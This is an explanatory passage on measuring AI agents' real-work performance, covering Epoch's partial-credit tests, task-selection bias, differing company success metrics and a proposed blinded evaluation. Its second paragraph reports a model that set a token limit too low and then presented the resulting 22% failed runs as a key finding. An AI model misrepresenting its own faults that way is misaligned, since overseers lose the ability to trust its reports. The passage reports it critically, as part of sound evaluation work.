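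*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. This score gives partial credit, unlike METR's success rate. A model that fully completed 65% of the tasks and got nothing right on the rest would have the same average as one that met 65% of the requirements on every task. The first model would save Epoch a lot of work, while someone would have to find and fix the faults in everything the second produced. Epoch's results were much closer to the second case, since every output would have needed revision or faced rejection if an employee had submitted it.

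In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the token limit too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A program that checked only whether the experiment ran and produced a report might have passed this work. Fable 5.1 was asked for a graphic in Epoch's style and produced a cluttered chart despite having many examples, while Epoch's designer made a simple one. The models generally did better at coding and data analysis than at work that required judgment or learning a style from examples.

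Epoch repeated the test in November with newer models. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six met the employee standard, including the two with the highest scores on Epoch's own index. A model can therefore lead on a broad range of benchmarks and still produce nothing that Epoch would accept from its staff without changes.

The test has a selection problem that makes its headline result less surprising. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually make an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that work. If Epoch removes each task once a model can do it, the remaining tasks will always be ones that AI fails. The number of tasks removed would then be a better sign of progress than the average score on the rest.

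Research projects leave even more room for competent work that produces no useful result. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents two research questions whose answers were still unpublished. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had already answered the questions rejected both results. A contribution ratio based on engineering steps would have been 100%, while the success rate was zero. Two questions are too few to estimate how often agents would succeed, and researchers who have already answered a question may be harder to satisfy than other readers. Still, the case shows that a project can run without human engineers and yet need someone to judge whether the result is any good.

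### Which jobs end up in the figures

Data from real work covers tasks that nobody invented for a benchmark, but the results depend on which tasks people choose to give an agent. People hand over jobs that they expect an agent to manage, so the success rate is higher than it would be on all their work. As agents improve, people also try them on harder jobs, so the success rate can stay the same. A fixed task suite avoids this problem because every model attempts the same tasks.

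Grouping jobs by length, as OpenAI does, only partly accounts for changes in the work people give agents. A researcher might have used agents for routine four-hour clean-ups in March and for four-hour investigations of strange results in October. Both would fall in the same group, although the investigations are much harder.

Each company also chooses what to count as success. Anthropic reports the share of its AI research and development that Claude "led", which The Rundown AI explains as completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. The index weights tasks by human working time and relies partly on Claude's own ratings. OpenAI's unaided success rate covers only the jobs its researchers delegated, while Google's 88% counts the code changes that people took part in. These figures measure different things, so comparing them directly could wrongly suggest that one company's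 agents are far ahead.

Human judgments aren't a perfect standard either. A maintainer may reject working code over style, and the METR study of maintainers needed a correction for this. Epoch's staff know their house style far better than an outside client would, so a chart they reject might satisfy someone else. But if a company wants to replace an employee with an agent, its staff's standard is the relevant one, even if it is fussy.

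A stronger comparison would choose the jobs before anyone knew who would do them. A company could list a month's work, pick a random sample, and give each job to both an employee and an agent working on a copy of the systems. The employee's working time would serve as the human time for each job. Colleagues would then review the results by the company's usual standard, without knowing whether the employee or the agent had produced them. For the reporting-software repair, the agent would start from the accountant's complaint about the March totals and could ask the accountant a question, as the employee could. Recording questions separately from corrections would show whether someone had to correct the agent's work or the agent only needed to know which totals looked odd.
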